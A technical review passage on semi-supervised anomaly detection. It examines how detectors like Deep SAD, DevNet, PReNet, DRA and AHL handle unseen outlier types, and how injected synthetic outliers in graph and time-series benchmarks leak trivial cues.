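Training on one known outlier type can bias a detector, but training on several might offset those biases. The last column of the Fashion-MNIST table supports this to some extent. On the seven classes that are neither shirts nor sneakers, Deep SAD's mean recall was 0.44 after training on shirts, 0.50 after training on sneakers and 0.66 after training on half of each. Including sneakers in training restored recall on boots and sandals, and including shirts kept it high on pullovers and coats.

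However, the detector still missed 95% of trousers, which don't closely resemble either class. Even when only a tenth of the labelled outliers were shirts, recall on trousers was 0.10, compared with 0.31 when all the labelled outliers were sneakers. Adding an outlier type far from the normal data therefore did not cancel the harm from a type close to it.

In *AnoOnly*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained Deep SAD on one, three or five of the nine outlier classes in CIFAR-10. Its ROC-AUC on the outlier classes left out of training depended on whether training used over-sampling, which repeats the few labelled outliers to give them more weight.

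| Known classes | ROC-AUC on unseen classes, no over-sampling | With over-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.751 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.776 |

Labelling more outlier types seems to worsen detection of unseen types in the middle column and improve it in the last. Neither trend is easy to interpret, because the test covers eight unseen classes when one class is known and four when five are known. Each run also used labels for 10% of the outliers, so more types meant fewer examples of each. The other 90% stayed in the unlabelled pool, which Deep SAD treats as normal, so the training data may have included unseen types.

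The comparison within each row is more reliable, since both detectors are tested on the same unseen classes. Over-sampling raised ROC-AUC on those classes by 0.033, 0.097 and 0.141. Zhou and colleagues had expected the repeated examples to make the detector fit the known classes too closely, but they concluded that learning too little from the labelled outliers was the bigger problem.

This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, whose detectors did worse on some types because the labels had so much influence. One difference is that Ye and colleagues used far more labels, with one labelled outlier for every ten normal inputs. In the CIFAR-10 data, outliers made up 5% of inputs and only a tenth of them had labels, or about one input in 200. With so few labels, Deep SAD without over-sampling reached only 0.722 on a single known class, so it had hardly learned that class either. Giving the labels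 more weight could help when there are this few and still do harm when there are many more.

Two other results suggest that a detector needs a few dozen labelled outliers before it benefits much from them. In the simulations of *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), detectors that use no labels were the best choice until the training data held about 20 to 50 outliers. Detectors that use labels then overtook them by improving, not because the others got worse. In *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022), a plain classifier trained with fewer than 64 outlier images did worse than a detector trained only on normal images. Both results concern the number of outliers, though, not the number of outlier types.

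Mantegazza and colleagues tested the effect of the number of outlier types separately. A wheeled robot filmed the corridors of office and university buildings, where they had staged most of the 16 types, such as puddles, open doors and screws on the floor. Their detector estimates the density of normal images, and they added a term to its loss that requires known outliers to score well above normal images. They trained it with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 randomly chosen outlier types and repeated the draw many times.

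ROC-AUC on unseen types did not fall as the detector was trained on more types, and it rose slightly beyond six types. It rose much more on known types. Because the researchers drew the types at random and averaged over the draws, this trend is less likely than the one on CIFAR-10 to come from a change in the test. The number of images probably doesn't explain it either, because each type had about 1,100 training images on average, and in a separate experiment the benefit of extra outlier images had levelled off at about 1,000.

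The detector's design may have preserved its ability to detect unseen types. After an initial compression, its network maps images one-to-one onto points, so it cannot discard a feature as the simple nut detector discarded width. The added term also stops having an effect once a known outlier scores far enough above the normal images, whereas Deep SAD keeps pushing known outliers away, though more weakly as their distance grows.

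But the robot experiment's result may also hide losses, because it pools all the unseen types into one figure. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Deep SAD trained with shirts as labelled outliers had a mean recall of 0.40 on the eight other outlier classes, slightly above Deep SVDD's 0.38, yet its recall was lower on five of the eight. In the robot experiment, training on more types did not make unseen types harder to detect on average, but detection could still have become much worse for a few of them.

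## How detectors designed for unseen types work and how they score

Training on labelled outliers can make a detector worse at finding other types, so researchers have designed detectors to learn from a few known outliers without this loss. Guansong Pang co-wrote the papers on four of them, DevNet, PReNet, DRA and AHL, and the later designs reuse parts of the earlier ones.

### DevNet: a fixed gap between scores

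DevNet trains a network to output the outlier score directly, instead of measuring a distance from a centre as Deep SAD does. Pang, Ding and colleagues first draw 5,000 random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the drawn numbers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the network gives an image x the score φ(x), the deviation of the image is

dev(x) = (φ(x) − μ) / σ

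The loss is |dev(x)| for a normal image and max(0, 5 − dev(x)) for a labelled outlier. With so many draws, μ is very close to 0 and σ very close to 1, so training pulls the scores of normal images toward 0 and pushes those of labelled outliers up to at least 5. Unlike Deep SAD's loss, this one stops pushing an outlier's score up once it reaches 5.

Most of a defective image looks normal. If the network treated a whole photograph of a scratched nut as abnormal, it would also learn that clean metal is abnormal. DevNet therefore scores small patches of the image separately and averages only the highest tenth of the patch scores.

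The loss depends only on the scores of normal images and known outliers. Pang, Ding and colleagues expect this training to produce a general picture of normality, so that any image that departs from it gets a high score, but the loss doesn't require this. If all the known outliers are nuts that are too heavy, the score may depend only on weight. The detector would miss wide nuts, as in the Deep SAD example, and would score nuts that are far too light below most good ones.

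They also give a theoretical argument, which defines the risk from unknown types as the fraction of the detector's accepted space that lies outside the training data. Scoring only the worst patches keeps the clean parts of defective images inside the accepted space, which makes the denominator larger. However, the argument doesn't show that the numerator, where undetected unknown types would lie, stays the same.

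Because the reference numbers come from a bell curve, Pang, Ding and colleagues treat a score above 1.96 as having only a 5% chance of coming from a normal image. (For an exact bell curve, the share above 1.96 is 2.5%.) But the loss pulls normal scores toward 0 without making them follow a bell curve, so the false positive rate at 1.96 could be higher or lower than intended. A user still needs normal validation data to set the threshold.

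DevNet has no normal-only version, because without labelled outliers its loss is lowest when every input gets the same score, close to 0. Evaluators therefore can't isolate the effect of its labels as they can by comparing Deep SAD with Deep SVDD. They have to compare DevNet with a different detector, and any gap in performance may come from something other than the labels.

### PReNet: learning from pairs

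Pang, Shen and colleagues train PReNet on pairs of inputs. The target is 8 for two labelled outliers, 4 for a labelled outlier and an unlabelled input, and 0 for two unlabelled inputs. The loss is the absolute difference between the network's output and the target. To score a new input, PReNet pairs it with 30 labelled outliers and 30 unlabelled inputs and averages the 60 outputs. The average should be (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for an outlier and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for a normal input.

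Pairing produces many training examples from a few labels. In the tests on network attacks, 60 labelled outliers and roughly 75,000 unlabelled records form about 4.5 million mixed pairs. Pang, Shen and colleagues argue that the pairs also carry information about how inputs interact, which helps PReNet recognise unknown types.

The equations they give don't support the part about interaction. The network computes features for each member of a pair separately, and the last layer adds up a weighted sum for each. The output for a pair is therefore

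output(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁) + v(x₂) + constant

where u and v each depend on one input only. How much an input adds to the output does not depend on its partner. When PReNet averages over the partners, the score of a new input x becomes (u(x) + v(x))/2 plus an amount that has nothing to do with x. The targets have the same additive form, since each labelled outlier adds 4.

PReNet thus ranks inputs much as a network that scored them one at a time would. Pairing may still help training, for example by repeating the few labelled outliers in many combinations. Pang, Shen and colleagues report that PReNet's PR-AUC on unknown attacks was 10% to 30% higher than its competitors', but all 28 of these tests use the same four attack types from one collection.

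### DRA: separate heads for different kinds of abnormality

DRA adds sources of information beyond the known outliers. Ding and colleagues use one network to extract features from an image and attach four small scoring networks, or heads, to it:

- The seen head learns to separate normal images from labelled outliers, in the same way as DevNet.
- The pseudo head learns to separate normal images from pseudo-outliers. For most datasets, Ding and colleagues make these by copying a random rectangle from a normal image, changing its colours and pasting it elsewhere in the image. For medical datasets, they borrow images from a glaucoma database.
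- The residual head works on differences from normal. It averages the features of five normal reference images and subtracts those of the image under test, location by location. It then learns which differences mark labelled outliers and pseudo-outliers.
- The normality head averages over the whole image, where the other heads look for the worst patches, and learns to separate normal images from both kinds of outlier.

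The outlier score is the sum of the scores from the seen, pseudo and residual heads minus the score from the normality head.

The residual head is the part designed most directly for unknown types. A new defect may share no features with a scratch, but both differ from a good nut, and that difference may be easier to recognise than the defect itself. However, the head learns which differences matter only from known outliers and pseudo-outliers.

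### AHL: practising on simulated families of outliers

DevNet and DRA treat the labelled outliers as one group. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, split the training data into many small problems so that the detector must handle outliers it did not train on.

They first sort the normal images into clusters. To build one small dataset, they pick a cluster of normal images and add a random selection of labelled outliers and pseudo-outliers. Each dataset has a training part and a checking part, which contain different normal clusters and have no outliers in common. AHL then repeats three steps:

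1. For each small dataset, a copy of the detector trains on the training part, using DevNet's loss.
2. The errors of all the copies on the checking parts determine how the weights of one shared detector change.
3. Every copy takes over the weights of the shared detector and starts again.

Some simulated datasets are more useful than others, so AHL also weights each copy. An additional network predicts a copy's next scores from its earlier ones, and copies whose predicted scores are closer to the true labels get more weight. After training, only the shared detector is used. AHL can be added to existing detectors, and Zhu and colleagues report that it substantially improved several of them in tests on nine datasets.

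The simulation can only be as varied as the outliers it uses. If all ten labelled nuts are scratched, every real outlier in the checking parts is another scratched nut, and only the pseudo-outliers can represent a new type. With one labelled nut, a dataset's training and checking parts can't both contain a real outlier. AHL may also help in a way that has little to do with outlier types. The checking part uses a different cluster of normal images, so the shared detector learns not to flag unfamiliar normal images, which should reduce false alarms.

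### Scores under the hard setting

Ding and colleagues tested DRA, DevNet, three other detectors that use labels, and KDAD, which trains only on normal data. They used the hard setting, in which all the test outliers are of unknown types. The table gives each detector's mean ROC-AUC over the possible choices of known type. Every detector except KDAD trained with ten labelled outliers.

| Dataset | KDAD | DevNet | DRA |
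|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.935 |
| Metal nut | 0.734 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| AITEX (fabric) | 0.580 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| ELPV (solar cells) | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.766 |
| Mastcam (Mars) | 0.644 | 0.588 | 0.695 |
| Hyper-Kvasir (digestive tract) | 0.403 | 0.822 | 0.844 |

DRA did better than KDAD on all six datasets and better than DevNet on five. The scores also vary widely between datasets. DRA scored from 0.695 on the Mars photographs to 0.945 on metal nuts.

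Ding and colleagues' results contradict their claim that the other label-using detectors do worse than KDAD on most of the datasets. With ten examples, DevNet beat KDAD on four of the six datasets, and each of the other three detectors beat it on three or four. With one example, these four detectors beat KDAD in 12 of 24 comparisons, and only one of them did worse than KDAD on most datasets.

Including Hyper-Kvasir exaggerates the rivals' advantage over KDAD, though. KDAD's ROC-AUC there is 0.403, which is below chance, so it tended to rate diseased tissue as more normal than healthy tissue. Without Hyper-Kvasir, the rivals beat KDAD in 11 of 20 comparisons with ten examples and 8 of 20 with one, and DRA's average lead over KDAD with ten examples falls from 0.17 to 0.12.

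Even on the other datasets, beating KDAD doesn't prove that labels helped. KDAD uses a different network from the label-using detectors, so labels aren't the only difference between them. KDAD is also just one normal-only detector, and the best one varies with the data.

Labels did not help on every split. DevNet had a lower ROC-AUC than KDAD on 11 of the 30, including eight of the nine on Mastcam. On ELPV, after training on defective monocrystalline cells, DevNet scored 0.599 on defective polycrystalline cells, compared with 0.796 for KDAD. The change in material may have been enough to undo the benefit of the labels. DRA scored lower than KDAD on only three splits, two of them by 0.002 or less.

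Adding more examples of a known type usually made the unknown types easier to find. When the number of labelled outliers, all of the same type, increased from one to ten, mean ROC-AUC over the six datasets rose from 0.670 to 0.768 for DevNet and from 0.764 to 0.820 for DRA. DRA improved on 24 of the 30 splits. This suggests that the detectors did more than fit the known type more closely, since that should have made them worse at detecting other types.

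However, training on a single example can be risky. Under the general setting, where the one labelled outlier can be of any type, DevNet's ROC-AUC on defective screws was 0.399, compared with 0.805 for KDAD and 0.903 for DRA. DevNet apparently learned from one defective screw to rank most of the others below good screws. With ten examples, its ROC-AUC was 0.970.

### When pseudo-outliers help and when they hurt

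Ding and colleagues also added DRA's heads one at a time, which shows how much each source of information contributes. These are the mean ROC-AUCs under the hard setting, again with ten labelled outliers.

| Dataset | Seen head only | Seen and pseudo heads | All four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.935 |
| AITEX | 0.687 | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| ELPV | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.766 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.844 |

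Pseudo-outliers improved detection of unknown types on three datasets but reduced it on all four splits of Hyper-Kvasir. Ding and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-outliers there differed too much from real lesions. All the heads share one feature network, so training on unrealistic pseudo-outliers can also change the features that the seen head uses.

The remaining heads more than made up for the loss. On Hyper-Kvasir, most of the recovery seems to come from the normality head. Adding it to the seen and pseudo heads raised ROC-AUC from 0.730 to 0.835, while adding only the residual head gave 0.727.

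Even with all four heads, the source of the pseudo-outliers can matter more than the design of the detector. On carpets, DRA scored 0.935 with pasted rectangles but 0.749 with photographs of other manufactured goods, which is below both DevNet (0.847) and KDAD (0.779). A photograph of a screw looks so unlike a carpet that training on it probably does little to help the network detect damaged carpet. On Hyper-Kvasir, DRA scored higher with images from the glaucoma database (0.844) than with pasted rectangles (0.751).

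Ding and colleagues appear to have chosen the source partly based on these results, so DRA's scores are probably somewhat higher than a user should expect.

Separate heads may also contribute less than the pseudo-outliers. SAOE, one of the rivals, trains on two kinds of pseudo-outlier but lacks DRA's other heads. It scored almost the same as DRA on AITEX (0.724) and Mastcam (0.697), but was far behind it on carpets (0.762) and Hyper-Kvasir (0.698).

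### What newer designs changed

Some later methods focus more on modeling normal data. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) represents normal images by several prototypes, which are learned reference points for different kinds of normal image. It uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion methods behind many image generators, to learn to move the features of normal images toward these prototypes.

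Using several prototypes addresses a weakness in DRA's residual head, which compares every image with a single average of five normal ones. AITEX contains seven fabrics, and an average over several of them may resemble none. An undamaged piece of cloth could then differ from the average as much as a damaged one does.

In 3D inspection tests by Liang and colleagues, several scores were near chance, so high scores on photographs do not guarantee similar performance on 3D scans.

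### An outside test of specialised detectors

The results so far come from people testing their own designs. WSADBench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in 2026, provides an independent test. It covers 36 algorithms and 61 datasets in more than 700,000 experiments, and it includes DevNet, PReNet and Deep SAD but not DRA or AHL.

It also includes general-purpose methods that were not designed for outlier detection. CatBoost uses boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. TabPFN and LimiX are tabular foundation models, large networks pretrained on many tables of data. Given a table of labelled examples, they predict the labels of new rows without further training. To use these models for outlier detection, Yao and colleagues label the known outliers 1 and all the unlabelled data 0.

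Their basic experiments draw the labelled outliers at random from all the outliers in a dataset, so they mostly measure how well a detector finds known types. The table gives average PR-AUC on 47 tabular datasets.

| Share of training outliers with labels | DevNet | PReNet | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.555 | 0.547 | 0.521 | 0.528 |
| 10% | 0.666 | 0.676 | 0.715 | 0.770 |
| 100% | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.883 | 0.900 |

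DevNet and PReNet led slightly when labels were very scarce and fell well behind as labels became plentiful. The slight lead is uncertain, because when Yao and colleagues compared families of methods using a single labelled outlier, the differences between the best families were not statistically significant.

Yao and colleagues tested whether specialised detectors make up for this disadvantage on known types by detecting unknown types better. They describe these tests as covering tabular datasets, but their appendix lists six image datasets, the same six that Ding and colleagues used for the hard setting. This is therefore a test by a different group on the same data.

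### Varying the distance from normal data

To control how hard the outlier types are to detect, Yao and colleagues compress the features with principal component analysis and measure how far each type lies from the centre of the normal data. They then divide the types into known and unknown in three ways. For each division, they vary the share of test outliers that belong to unknown types from 0% to 100%.

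| Setting | Known types | Unknown types | Result for specialised detectors, by PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Far from normal | Near normal | Ahead at 0% unknown, behind at moderate shares |
| II | Near normal | Far from normal | Behind tabular foundation models at every share |
| III | Near normal | Near normal | Behind tabular foundation models at every share |

Setting I resembles the situation of a factory that has labelled its most obvious defects and now has to find subtle ones. This is probably common, because people tend to notice obvious defects first. When the test set contained only known types, the specialised detectors DevNet, PReNet and FEAWAD had the highest PR-AUC. As the share of unknown types grew, they fell below both the tabular foundation models and the boosted trees.

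In settings II and III, the specialised detectors were already behind when the test contained no unknown types, so unknown types alone can't explain their poor results when the share of those types was higher. Only in setting I did the specialised detectors have an advantage that disappeared when the types changed.

By contrast, the PR-AUC of GANomaly, which scores inputs by how poorly it reconstructs them, stayed fairly steady in most tests. It rose with the share of unknown types in setting II, where those types lie far from normal data and are easy to find. But GANomaly was generally no better than detectors that use no labels.

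A change in the mix of outlier types is enough to produce the reversal in setting I, even if neither detector changes. Suppose a specialised detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on known types and 0.60 on unknown ones, while boosted trees have 0.93 and 0.75. Pooled ROC-AUC is a weighted average of the two scores, so the specialised detector leads when unknown types make up less than 25% of the outliers and trails when they make up more. The same crossing occurs whenever one detector is better than another on known types and worse on unknown ones, and the scores at 0% and 100% unknown types determine the pooled score at any mix. PR-AUC is not a simple weighted average, but the mix of types affects it in a similar way.

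The steep fall also has two causes. The unknown types in setting I are unfamiliar, and they are closer to normal data than the known types, which makes them harder for almost any detector. GANomaly's scores were low to begin with and had little room to fall, so their steadiness doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty. Comparing detectors at a given share is more reliable, because the test is the same for all of them.

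### Whether specialised detectors memorise

Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors memorise the labelled outliers instead of learning patterns that generalise. They illustrate this with maps of the scores that three detectors give to metal nuts in setting I. DevNet's high scores form narrow regions around the known outliers, and unknown outliers nearby score close to zero. LimiX gives high scores to both known and unknown outliers, while GANomaly gives low scores to both and produces many false alarms.

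Memorising would explain the maps, but so would the way the experiment labels its data. In the run that produced the maps, 10% of the known outliers had labels. If Yao and colleagues split the nuts 70:30 between training and test, as they do in their appendix, about 16 nuts of each type were available for training, and only one or two had labels. In the appendix tests, the unlabelled ones join the background data, which DevNet treats as normal. If the same holds here, DevNet was trained to treat one or two scratched nuts as abnormal and a dozen or more others as normal. Narrow regions around the labelled nuts would then fit the training data reasonably well. LimiX did better with the same labels, so the labels can't be the whole explanation, but they may account for much of DevNet's behaviour.

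Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that DevNet does more than memorise. In their tests on metal nuts, it had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.965 on unknown defect types with ten labelled examples, and 0.855 with one. Their version scored image patches, and the good nuts it trained on had no unlabelled defects among them. Each defect type served in turn as the known one, including types close to normal. WSADBench runs its methods on fixed tables of features with default settings, so its results are evidence against DevNet's loss function in that set-up and weaker evidence against the image version.

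It is also unclear why the general-purpose methods lose less performance on unseen types. Yao and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps the foundation models and that combining many trees helps CatBoost, but they don't test either idea. They could have tested the second by comparing CatBoost with a single tree. The finding is surprising because these methods work as plain classifiers, and Lau and colleagues found that a plain classifier ranked two kinds of unseen network attack worse than chance. Both results can be true, since a method can lose less performance than its competitors and still detect unseen types badly.

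### What distance from normal data leaves out

Varying the distance of outliers from normal data is useful because it separates obvious outliers from subtle ones, but distance does not measure how similar the known and unknown types are. A nut that is 2 standard deviations too heavy and one that is 2 standard deviations too light are equally far from the average good nut, yet training on heavy nuts may not help a detector find light ones. Setting III does not distinguish between two types that are close together and two that lie on opposite sides of the normal data.

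Measuring distance from a single centre causes another problem when normal data fall into groups. If a factory makes small nuts of width 10 and large ones of width 30, the centre is 20, so a nut of width 20 would count as very close to normal even though no good nut resembles it. AITEX, with its seven fabrics, and ELPV, with its two kinds of solar cell, may have this structure. Measuring distance to the nearest normal examples instead would avoid the problem.

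The three settings also omit the case in which both known and unknown types lie far from normal data. Testing it would show whether the specialised detectors keep their initial lead from setting I when the type changes but the difficulty stays about the same. If they do, the reversal would come mainly from how subtle the unknown types are. A fall as steep as in setting I would be much better evidence of memorising.

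Yao and colleagues come closest to such a test in their appendix, where they ignore distance and follow the class-based splits of Ding and colleagues, again varying the share of unknown types in the test. They include only datasets with at least two types of outlier and at least 15 samples. They report that the trends in both PR-AUC and ROC-AUC match those in the main experiments. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on the choice of metric or on sorting the types by distance.

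However, these results appear as curves that pool known and unknown types, with no separate result for each held-out type. A class-based split can pair an obvious known type with a subtle unknown one, or the reverse, and averaging over splits mixes the two cases. The curves support including CatBoost and a tabular foundation model in any comparison of label-using detectors, but a factory with labelled scratches can't use them to determine whether either method would find its bent nuts.

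## What goes wrong when test outliers are synthetic

A factory that has no photographs of bent nuts can't measure how well its detector finds them. It could edit photographs of good nuts to make the nuts look bent, then test on those. The edited photographs would be injected outliers, which are artificial outliers that an evaluator adds to a test set by altering real data or generating new data.

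Evaluators usually inject outliers because they have too few real ones. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, tested software that looks for errors in a bank's daily risk calculations. Their data covered 183 trades over 129 trading days and contained no verified errors, so they created eight kinds of error themselves. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, asked hundreds of research groups that had published on anomaly detection for data for a new benchmark, but received none. Even a company with many real outliers may have only one type, and it then has to inject another to test a detector on a type it wasn't trained on.

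Injecting synthetic outliers into test data may leave a trace that real outliers would not have. A detector that picks up the trace will do well in the test but may fail in use.

### Extra links and long vectors

The best-documented case comes from graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and each node has a list of attributes, such as which words the paper uses. Researchers look for structural outliers, whose links are abnormal, and contextual outliers, whose attributes don't fit those of their neighbours.

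Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection*, examined the standard method for injecting both kinds, which they traced through 11 papers. To make structural outliers, the method picks 15 random nodes and links each of them to all the others, forming a clique, on the idea that unrelated nodes shouldn't be so closely connected. But the clique also gives each node up to 14 new links, while nodes in their three citation networks average only 2.8 to 4.5 links. (Huang and colleagues report 1.4 to 2.3 because they divide links by nodes, which counts each link once instead of at both ends.) A detector can therefore find a node with 14 extra links by counting links, without considering which nodes they lead to.

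To make a contextual outlier, the recipe draws 50 other nodes at random and finds the one whose attributes differ most from those of the chosen node. It then copies that node's attributes onto the chosen node. The copied attributes are real, so they should look odd only beside the node's neighbours. However, the recipe measures difference by Euclidean distance, which favours long vectors. Let t be the original attributes, s those of a candidate and α the angle between them. Then

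‖s − t‖² = ‖s‖² − 2‖s‖‖t‖ cos α + ‖t‖²

For a given t and α, this distance is smallest when ‖s‖ = ‖t‖ cos α and grows with ‖s‖ beyond that point. Since s and t come from the same data, s is longer than t half the time. And ‖t‖ cos α is never more than ‖t‖ and usually less, so ‖s‖ exceeds it more than half the time. In those cases, a longer candidate is also a more distant one. (The argument assumes that a vector's length is unrelated to its direction.)

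This shows only that the recipe tends to pick long vectors, but the effect can be extreme. Two papers that share almost no words have vectors at nearly a right angle, so cos α is about 0 and the squared distance is about ‖s‖² + ‖t‖². The most distant of the 50 candidates is then the one with the longest vector. A random normal node would have a longer vector than all 50 with probability 1/51, so ranking nodes by vector length alone would give a ROC-AUC of 50/51, or 0.98. Huang and colleagues measured nearly 0.98 on all four of their graphs. In a citation network, the "contextual outliers" were therefore largely papers with many recorded words.

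Using fewer candidates helps for the same reason. With 5 candidates instead of 50, vector length could score at most 5/6, or 0.83, and with a single random candidate it would do no better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that the leak shrank as they reduced the number of candidates. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which ignores length, removed the leak on some graphs but not all.

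Huang and colleagues also built a baseline, DegNorm, that learns nothing from the data. It puts a node's number of links and its vector length on a common scale and adds them. On graphs made with the standard recipe, DegNorm had a higher ROC-AUC than all five published neural-network detectors on the citation networks Cora (0.893) and Citeseer (0.939). It came second on PubMed and third on Flickr, less than 0.015 behind the best detector each time. The comparison favoured the published detectors, because the researchers stopped training each one when its test ROC-AUC peaked.

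### Published detectors with less of the leak

Huang and colleagues then weakened the leak for structural outliers in two ways. They first mixed cliques of 3, 5, 10 and 15 nodes, so that many outliers gained only a few links. Counting links still beat the published detectors on all three citation networks. They then dropped cliques and replaced each chosen node's neighbours with random nodes from other communities, which left its number of links unchanged. The table gives ROC-AUC with mixed cliques, then with replaced neighbours.

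| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 0.923 → 0.838 | 0.947 → 0.770 | 0.888 → 0.853 | 0.572 → 0.917 |
| AnomalyDAE | 0.913 → 0.770 | 0.922 → 0.673 | 0.897 → 0.566 | 0.625 → 0.898 |
| DONE | 0.903 → 0.762 | 0.899 → 0.664 | 0.887 → 0.659 | 0.552 → 0.541 |
| CoLA | 0.807 → 0.658 | 0.892 → 0.743 | 0.870 → 0.752 | 0.571 → 0.632 |

On the citation networks, every score fell by between 0.035 and 0.331. On PubMed, AnomalyDAE went from first of the four to last. This suggests the detectors had relied heavily on the number of links.

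The two kinds of injection differ in difficulty as well as in what they leak, so the falls on the citation networks may not be entirely due to the missing leak. The difference in difficulty is clear on Flickr, a social network. Its nodes have about 63 links each on average, so joining a clique hardly changes a node's link count, and all four detectors did poorly on cliques there. Replacing all of a node's neighbours is a much bigger change, and two of the detectors found those outliers easily.

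Huang and colleagues' own detector scored highest on all four graphs under both kinds of injection. It measures how much a node's neighbours differ from one another, and replacing them with nodes from other communities increases that difference. The test with replaced neighbours therefore suits their detector particularly well, but this doesn't explain its lead on cliques.

*BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 14 detectors, provides separate evidence of a leak in the attributes. Its contextual outliers were injected in a similar way, again by copying the attributes of the most distant candidate. One of the detectors, MLPAE, is an autoencoder that uses only attributes, not links, so it shouldn't be able to find a node whose attributes are odd only compared with its neighbours'. Yet it had the highest ROC-AUC on contextual outliers in all three graphs (0.889, 0.986 and 0.944),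 tied with a second detector on two of them.

### The same detectors on real graph outliers

Liu and colleagues also ran the detectors on six graphs with real outliers, five of which most of the detectors could process. The table averages their ROC-AUCs for five detectors.

| Detector | Injected outliers (Cora and Amazon) | Real outliers (five graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| AnomalyDAE | 0.846 | 0.625 |
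| DONE | 0.826 | 0.542 |
| DOMINANT | 0.820 | 0.623 |
| Radar | 0.684 | 0.678 |
| ANOMALOUS | 0.638 | 0.678 |

Radar and ANOMALOUS, two older methods without neural networks, were among the weaker detectors on injected outliers but had the best averages on real ones. Someone who chose a detector by its results on injected outliers would have rejected both.

These averages are unreliable because one of the real graphs has only five outliers and another has six. The larger graphs are more informative. On Reddit, with 366 outliers, no detector averaged above 0.572. A detector trained with labels had reached 0.746, so the outliers can be detected to some extent, but their link patterns and similarity to their neighbours are much like those of normal nodes. On Weibo, another social network, most detectors did well. Its outliers happen to combine both injected patterns. Their neighbours are more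 closely linked to one another than those of normal nodes, and their attributes are very different from their neighbours'. Success on injected outliers therefore carried over to real outliers that had the same form.

### Trivial outliers and wrong labels in time series

Wu and Keogh criticised the most widely used benchmarks for time series, which are measurements ordered by time, such as server load or a heartbeat. The flaws they describe occur in both the synthetic and the real series in these benchmarks, so using real data is not enough to avoid them.

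Many of the outliers in Yahoo's benchmark were trivial to find. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic code solves it, using operations such as the mean or the difference between consecutive values. Their line for this benchmark flags a point when the jump from the previous value exceeds a limit, which can depend on the average and spread of recent jumps. It solved 316 of the 367 series, 193 of which needed only a fixed limit. It solved a larger share of the synthetic series (272 of 300) than of the real ones (44 of 67).

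Wu and Keogh used the labels to choose the best threshold for each series, so their line of code is not a working detector, and its 86% is not comparable with the score of a detector tuned without the test labels. It does show that a single simple feature separates most of the outliers from the normal data. If the known and unknown outlier types in a benchmark are all sudden jumps, a detector that finds both has shown very little ability to generalise.

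The density of outliers was often unrealistic too. In three of the series from NASA, more than half of the test data is one continuous stretch marked as abnormal. Long stretches raise the base rate. They also inflate scores under a convention called point adjustment, which counts a whole stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. A detector that flags 1% of points at random would be credited with finding a stretch of 300 points 95% of the time.

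Wrong labels are harder to notice. A series of New York taxi demand has five labelled outliers, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a protest march. A detector that found only those events would have all of them counted as false alarms. Wu and Keogh also attribute the outlier labelled as the New York marathon to a clock change on the same day. Injecting outliers into real data doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because any real outliers already there still count as normal. An injected outlier can also be normal. One of the bank's artificial errors sets a value to zero, but Peysakhovich and Sieradzki note that zero can be correct for a trade that is about to end.

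Finally, many outliers came near the end of a series, probably because recording stops when a machine fails. A rule that always picks the last point would then do well.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning four popular benchmarks and built a replacement, the UCR archive, in which every test series has exactly one outlier. Some of these outliers are real and confirmed by a second source. In one example, a pulse reading contains a subtle irregularity, and an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat. Other outliers were made by inserting real data. For example, Wu and Keogh took a recording of the right foot of a person who walked with a limp and replaced one step with a step of the left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could spot the change, but only after careful inspection.

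Later researchers accepted much of the criticism but not all of the remedy. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) lists the assumption that an outlier appears only once in a series as one of the flaws of existing benchmarks. It uses TSB-AD (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024), a benchmark that corrects inconsistent labels and places outliers more realistically. Having one outlier per series makes scoring simple, because the detector only has to locate it. But the detector never has to decide whether there is an outlier, so the test doesn't measure false alarms at a chosen threshold. Wu and Keogh acknowledge this and suggest measuring false alarms separately.

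Results on the repaired benchmark support their suspicion that much of the apparent progress was an illusion. Park and Kang report that large neural networks showed no significant advantage over simpler methods in stricter tests, and that their own small network outperformed the large ones on TSB-AD.

### When training and test outliers share a source

An injected outlier is a poor test of unknown types if the detector's builders have already used the same kind of artificial outlier in training or tuning. This is true even if the outlier is realistic, correctly labelled and hard to find.

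Suppose the nut factory trains a detector on pseudo-outliers made by pasting small patches onto photographs of good nuts. To imitate an unknown defect, the evaluator pastes patches of rust onto other photographs. No rust appeared in training, but both sets of images have the sharp edges of a pasted patch. The detector may score very well by finding these edges and then miss real rust, which has no such edges.

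Detectors that learn from pseudo-outliers perform differently depending on how closely those pseudo-outliers resemble the test outliers. For example, DRA's results on damaged carpets depended heavily on the source of its pseudo-outliers. If an evaluator injects outliers into the test set that resemble the pseudo-outliers, the detector will therefore look better than it is.

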